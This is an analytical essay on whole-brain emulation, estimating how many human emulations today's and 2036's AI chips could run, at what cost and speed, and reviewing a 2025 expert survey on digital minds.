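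Researchers will probably emulate small brains before large ones, because small brains are easier to study. They can record most of a young zebrafish's brain, stimulate chosen cells, and then scan the same fish. They can't record most of a mouse's brain this way, because microscopes can follow individual neurons only in its outer millimetre or so. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to use small animals to learn how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply the result to larger brains. Teams would also want to practise on many mice, and probably monkeys, before scanning a human brain, since the scan destroys it.

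But the same plan could make the last steps very quick. If researchers could predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, they would no longer need to record whole brains, and methods for mapping wiring already work across species. Some evidence suggests such predictions are possible. In mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Another team trained a network on the visual cortex of several mice, and could then adapt it to new mice by retraining only its input and output stages. But training on two other zebrafish did not help a model predict the activity of a third. Mice also live only two or three years, so researchers can't use them to test whether the rules hold for decades of human learning.

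There is still no worm emulation, but a good mouse emulation could arrive first, so people who expect a worm emulation to warn them might get no warning. Many of the worm's neurons don't fire the sharp electrical pulses that mammalian neurons do, and they depend heavily on chemicals that spread beyond the synapses. Neuroscientists know much more about the electrical behaviour of cells in mouse cortex.

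Even a general modelling method would still need a scan of a human brain. Modelling is the harder problem, but the human scan may still come last, because few investors would spend billions on it before a model had worked in mice. They would risk discovering afterwards that they had failed to label some essential protein. After a success in mice, a team would have to scan 2,400 times as much tissue. To finish in a year, it would need about 16,000 fast microscopes of a kind nobody has built yet, and manufacturing them would also take time. Several years of warning are therefore likely, unless some government or company had already paid for human scans.

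The warning might be hard to recognise. Eon's fly made headlines about uploading in 2026 even though it did not emulate a fly's brain, and more announcements like it could lead people to ignore a real emulation. A better sign would be an animal emulation that learned over several days as the living animal does, in tests its makers had not used to build it.

Animal emulations would not reduce the overhang, because a mouse emulation can't do a person's job and computers would keep getting cheaper while the human scan was under way. The emulations would give governments time to write rules, and investors could use the same time to buy chips.

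## 2025–2026: how many emulations today's computers could run

If a laboratory announced a complete human scan and a working model tomorrow, the number of emulations that could run at once would be the number of suitable chips in the world divided by the number each emulation needs. Researchers know the number of chips to within a factor of about two, but estimates of what one emulation needs differ by a factor of ten million.

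### Counting the chips

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch had earlier estimated 15 million. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million were running by then, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If sales have kept up that pace, chipmakers will have sold about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and data centres will be running about 41 million of them, assuming three months for installation.

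The 2026 memo that supplied the count of 170 trillion connections uses 40 million for the same date. That number comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which was made when the world had 10 million. The forecast counted all existing chips, not only those running, but sales have exceeded it, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, 40 million is a reasonable estimate of the number of chips running now.

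Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. An emulation would need more precise arithmetic and a lot of memory, so chips with the same rating might differ in how much of an emulation they could run. The count also leaves out ordinary processors and the graphics cards in home computers.

### What one emulation needs

The memo's most detailed calculation uses data that Zanichelli and colleagues published with their report. Each model neuron has five segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and each connection grows temporarily stronger or weaker with use. The program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so each second of brain time takes 10,000 steps. Simulating a neuron takes 3.45 million operations per second, and simulating a connection takes 80,000. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections, the total is about 1.4 × 10^19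 FLOP/s, 98% of it for the connections.

An H100 can do 67 trillion operations of this kind per second. It is much faster at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, the main work in AI models, but the brain's wiring is too sparse for an emulation to use that extra speed. At the lower rate, one emulation needs about 209,000 chips, so 40 million chips could run about 190.

An AI system helped write the memo and drafted most of the appendices containing these figures, so they are worth checking. The neuron figure comes to 690 operations per segment per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range from a few hundred to well over a thousand for neurons of this type, and say that two to five segments are probably enough in many situations. The connection figure comes to 8 operations per step, which is reasonable for a model that tracks three changing quantities.

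Memory bandwidth limits the number of emulations more than arithmetic does. A program that updates every connection at every step has to read about 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion connections, 10,000 times a second. An H100 reads its memory at about 3 terabytes per second, so one emulation would need 9 million chips. Arranging the data carefully might reduce that to 900,000. The world's chips could therefore run between 4 and 44 emulations, compared with the 190 that their arithmetic speed alone would allow.

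Most of this work is unnecessary because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so a connection receives no signal in more than 99.9% of the steps. An event-driven program updates each connection only when a signal arrives, using a formula to work out how its state has changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per signal. If each connection receives one signal a second, the computation per connection falls 800-fold. The whole program speeds up much less, perhaps 10 to 50 times, because the neurons still need an update at every step and signals take time to travel between chips.

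Memory then becomes the limit. The program has to store the strength, recent history and destination of every connection, which takes about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes) even with many of the numbers in a compact 16-bit format. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one emulation would fill more than 40,000 of them. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, which assumes that the program can drop many of the weakest connections and still behave correctly. Nobody has tested this on a realistic model of a brain. The world could run about 2,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each, or about 1,000 if the program kept every connection.

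The memo's conversion from operations to chips includes the saving from 16-bit numbers twice, so the arithmetic needs about 9,000 chips, not 5,000. The error doesn't change the result, because memory requires more chips than either figure, but more segments per neuron could. Event-driven programs don't reduce the computation for the neurons themselves, so if each neuron needed a hundred segments instead of five, the arithmetic alone would take about 46,000 chips. At the Roadmap's level 5, which allows for thousands of segments per neuron, one emulation would need 149 million chips.

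At the other extreme, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the human brain at the tasks it performs. Fifteen H100s can supply that, and 40 million could supply it 2.7 million times over. But his estimate covers any well-designed program that can do what a brain does, including an ordinary AI system. An emulation has to store one particular person's connections, and fifteen H100s have only 1.2 terabytes of memory, about 1/1,700 of what the memo's slimmed-down 2-petabyte version needs. Even if each connection took a single byte, with no record of which neurons it joins, the 170 trillion connections would fill about 2,100 chips, and the world could run at most 19,000 emulations.

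| Estimate | Chips per emulation | Emulations on 40 million chips | Rent per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap level 5 | 149 million | None in real time | $300 million |
| Five segments, every connection updated at every step (arithmetic only) | 209,000 | 190 | $420,000 |
| Five segments, event-driven, limited by memory | 20,000 | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Matching the brain's abilities, without emulating it | 15 | 2.7 million | $30 |

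Engineers might narrow the gap between the last two rows by training a small neural network to imitate a running emulation. According to the memo, this could work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour. Capturing how someone's beliefs and memories change over years is harder, because the training data would have to come from running the full emulation through those years. The small network would also be closer to a simulation, in the Roadmap's sense, than to an emulation.

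### Who could run them

The chips running one emulation have to exchange signals thousands of times a second, so they need to be in the same data centre. At 20,000 chips per emulation, a site the size of Colossus 1 in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, could run 15 emulations. xAI, which built it, plans to expand a second site to about 1.4 million, enough for 70. Chips scattered among thousands of smaller buildings could not contribute much, so 2,000 emulations is probably too high an estimate for the whole world.

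Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing each leading developer was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, enough for 87 emulations, and was probably slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. Google as a whole owned about 5 million, but it rents much of that to other companies. A government could assemble more by seizing every chip within its borders, as Shulman thought governments might. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so the United States could run about 1,400 emulations this way and China about 200.

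### How fast they could think

A real-time emulation must finish each 0.1-millisecond step, including the exchange of signals between chips, within 100 microseconds. At five times real time the limit is 20 microseconds, and at ten times it is 10. If the work is split across 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. This rules out ten times real time, but five times is possible in theory and leaves 9 microseconds per step for connections and messages.

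Adding chips would shorten the time spent on arithmetic but not the time spent sending messages, and it would make each emulation more expensive. At 100 times real time, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single round trip across the network, so no time would remain for computing. Today's machines cannot reach the far higher speeds that Salamon and Bostrom imagined. A better program could send messages between distant brain regions less often, since real nerve signals also take time to arrive, but neighbouring cells would still need frequent contact. Engineers could also design special chips, but these would come after the breakthrough and so would not be part of any overhang.

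No simulation of this size has come near real time. The largest so far, the simplified 2024 run on about 14,000 graphics processors, was 120 times slower than a brain. If its speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, running in real time would take 1.7 million chips. That is 84 times the memo's central figure of 20,000, which is for a much more detailed model. The memo's figure therefore describes a program that nobody has written, and the first working version would probably need many more chips.

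For the fruit fly, by contrast, the hardware overhang already exists. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. If someone developed a faithful model of a fly tomorrow, existing chips could run millions of copies.

### What an hour would cost

Twenty thousand chips at $2 an hour each cost $40,000 an hour. The memo compares this with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour, so the emulation is 200 times as expensive at real time and 40 times as expensive at five times real time. Running one all year would cost about $350 million, and more at today's prices, since chip rents have risen during 2026. An H100 draws 700 watts and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so one emulation would need about 28 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a brain.

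At the same prices, an emulation that stores each connection individually could not compete with even a very well-paid person. For $200 an hour, an employer can rent 100 chips with 8 terabytes of memory between them, which is less than half a bit for each of the 170 trillion connections. An emulation that thought five times as fast could justify 500 chips, but that is still only about two bits per connection.

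AI systems are cheaper still. A leading language model uses about 3,000 tokens (fragments of words) to write a 2,000-word memo, which costs between 3 and 9 cents. An emulated person would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, so the same memo would cost over a million times as much. This comparison is unfair if the emulated person writes a better memo. Comparing hardware partly avoids this problem. A copy of such a model occupies perhaps 8 to 16 chips, so the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies. The emulation's work would have to be worth more than that of all the copies combined, which is hard to believe for ordinary office work.

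### Whether there is an overhang now

If emulation needs level 5 detail, there is no overhang, because all the AI chips in the world together would run one emulation at about a quarter of real time. Computing would be the last technology to arrive.

If an emulation needs 209,000 or 20,000 chips, the world could run more than one copy, which is an overhang in the literal sense. But at $30,000 a chip, the hardware for each copy would cost about $6.3 billion or $600 million, so Sandberg's overshoot would be far below 1 in either case. A breakthrough today would look like the one Miller imagined in 2008, in which rich companies and governments run a few copies at a large loss.

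Two thousand emulations running at five times real time would do as much thinking as at least 10,000 people, and all of them could be copies of the best engineer available, so they could still matter to whoever controlled them. But they would need every AI chip in the world, which would rent for about $700 billion a year. One per cent of the chips would run 20 emulations, too few to change an economy or set off the rapid improvement that Shulman described.

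Only the estimate of 15 chips gives a large overhang, because each copy would cost less than half a million dollars. If that estimate described an emulation, it would justify Hanson's fears about a late breakthrough in modelling.

### A breakthrough in 2036

If the scan and the model arrive ten years from now, the number of emulations that computers could run will depend on how many chips people buy in the meantime. Two cases give a wide range.

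In the slow case, annual spending on chips stays at its 2026 level, which will buy about 32 million H100-equivalents that year. Performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, the long-run rate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If chips last five years, about 1.6 billion H100-equivalents would be running in 2036, 40 times as many as now.

In the fast case, the stock grows 2.5-fold every year, the rate at which quarterly sales have grown since 2024 according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The stock would reach about 380 billion H100-equivalents.

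The table also accounts for memory, which has grown more slowly than processing power. If both trends continue, an H100-equivalent in 2036 will have less than a third of an H100's memory, so the memory-limited emulation will need about 72,000 H100-equivalents instead of 20,000.

| Estimate | End of 2026 | 2036, slow case | 2036, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap level 5 | 0.3 | 11 | 2,600 |
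| Five segments, every connection updated at every step (arithmetic only) | 190 | 7,700 | 1.8 million |
| Five segments, event-driven, limited by memory | 2,000 | 22,000 | 5.3 million |
| Matching the brain's abilities, without emulating it | 2.7 million | 110 million | 25 billion |

In the slow case, ten more years of waiting would not suddenly change the labour market. Twenty-two thousand emulations is about the staff of one large company, and each would still need about $135 million of hardware. That price would have to halve seven more times to reach the $1 million at which emulations might compete with workers.

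In the fast case, millions of emulations could start within months. But if performance per dollar keeps doubling only every two and a half years, this would require spending to rise about 600-fold by 2036. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. The fast case would need several times today's world output, which would be possible only if AI had already transformed the world by making the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

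### If AI supplies the missing technology

Even without such growth, human-level AI will probably come before emulation. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, while the memo forecasts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. An AI that could do scientific research might then find the missing model, which would make the breakthrough late and sudden.

According to the memo, AI could remove most of the intellectual delays. It could trace neurons through the images at almost no cost in human labour, and design experiments better than people do. It could not hurry the physical work, and most of that has to happen in order:

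1. Work out how neurons respond and learn. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.
2. Test the whole method on mice. Even an optimistic cycle of scanning, building, testing and correcting takes two months.
3. Scan a human brain. Chemical preparation takes several weeks at least, and the imaging takes as long as the number of microscopes allows.

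The total is about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. It would more likely take over a year, especially if a cautious team started with monkeys.

A large stock of chips could shorten the first step, because researchers could simulate the molecules inside a single synapse to see how it changes, instead of growing neurons. The memo extrapolates from a simulation of one chemical pathway in one tiny branch of a neuron, in which ten seconds of activity took about 2,400 processor-core hours. A complete simulation of learning at one synapse might take between 10,000 and a million hours on an H100. A million such simulations would occupy all of the world's AI chips for between ten days and three years. These numbers are very rough, and AI might also find much faster methods. But they undermine the assumption that chips would sit idle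 until the model is found, because researchers could use the same chips to search for it.

If AI does most of this work, earlier research matters less than Sandberg hoped when he proposed speeding up neuroscience. By the memo's estimate, $100 million spent before human-level AI would bring the first emulation forward by only about a week, since the AI would redo nearly all the research faster. That estimate is unreliable because it multiplies several guesses together. It also assumes that AI arrives soon and can do laboratory science well. If AI remained poor at experiments, the early money would be worth much more.

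### Chips that already have a job

AI chips are already in heavy use, whereas the hardware-overhang argument imagines computers with nothing to run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand for the output of language models is growing roughly tenfold a year, which may already be faster than supply. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they kept growing a third faster than the industry, they would be using about 80% of running AI chips within five years.

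Anyone who wanted to run an emulation would have to outbid these companies. If 20,000 chips can earn $40,000 an hour running AI models, their owner has no reason to switch them to an emulated lawyer who earns $200. Cheaper chips would not change this, because they make AI cheaper too. Emulations would spread only if they did more valuable work per chip than AI, and the memo's author thinks they never will. The brain evolved under severe limits on energy and materials, and much of its computing goes to tasks like controlling the body. A faithful copy would inherit all of this, while AI developers can leave it out.

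This argument is strong for work that any capable mind could do, and weaker where customers want a particular person. Someone who is dying might pay to continue as an upload, and a family might pay to keep a parent. At $350 million a year, only a few people could afford it. If prices fell a thousandfold, there could be many uploads even if almost none had jobs. Their number would depend on how many people wanted to be uploaded and could pay, and would probably grow over years.

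Governments might also prefer to have copies of a trusted person, working at high speed, check what AI systems are doing. The memo gives several reasons for doubt. The copies would be slow and expensive, and the scan would kill the volunteer. Small chemical changes alter people's personalities, so a slightly wrong model could produce somebody who was effectively drunk or insane. Researchers can also see more of what happens inside an AI system than inside a person. But that is an odd reason to choose an AI as the supervisor, because a supervisor is needed precisely when people don't trust what they can see inside an AI.

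Emulations would have more influence if governments agreed to stop developing AI. The memo gives about a 1% chance that such a halt holds and emulations prove useful. A halt would also restore the overhang. Companies would own tens of millions of chips, or perhaps billions by 2036, with much less to run on them, so the price of renting them would fall. A team that then built a working emulation could run copies on as many machines as it could pay for, and the copies would have no AI to compete with. This is the most likely way for the original argument to prove correct.

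### What experts expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, conducted in February and March 2025. It asked about digital minds, meaning computer systems that have subjective experience. Both conscious emulations and conscious AI systems would count.

Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely systems to be capable of experience in principle, with a median probability of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But they thought the first digital mind was more likely to be a machine-learning system (median 50%) than a brain simulation (median 15%). Some cited the amount of money going into AI, and others cited the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ended in 2023 without reaching its most ambitious goals. One reason participants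 gave for expecting emulation after human-level AI was that the reverse order would require a coordinated halt to AI development.

Participants gave a median 27.5% chance that any digital mind would come before human-level AI. An emulation coming first is only one way that could happen, so they presumably thought it even less likely.

They also expected digital minds to multiply quickly. The survey's median estimates were that digital minds together would have as much capacity for welfare (roughly, for being benefited or harmed) as a thousand people one year after the first digital mind, a million people after two years, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. Participants named a compute overhang as one cause, since chips that had been training AI systems could switch to running digital minds. They compared this with ChatGPT, where each new model reaches hundreds of millions of users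 as soon as OpenAI releases it.

These answers don't apply to emulations. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and one participant's calculation gave each mind 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure for matching the brain's abilities. If each emulation needs the memo's 20,000 chips, a thousand would use half the chips now running. A million would need 500 times as many chips as are now running, and reaching that number would take almost seven years even if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year. Some participants also thought that brain simulations would face more obstacles to rapid growth than AI systems would.

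The mean estimates were much longer than the medians, at about 13 years for a thousand people and 89 years for a billion, because a few participants expected growth to take centuries. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The survey is better evidence about the order of arrival than about a population explosion, because participants could draw on decades of slow progress in brain simulation but had no precedent for such an explosion.
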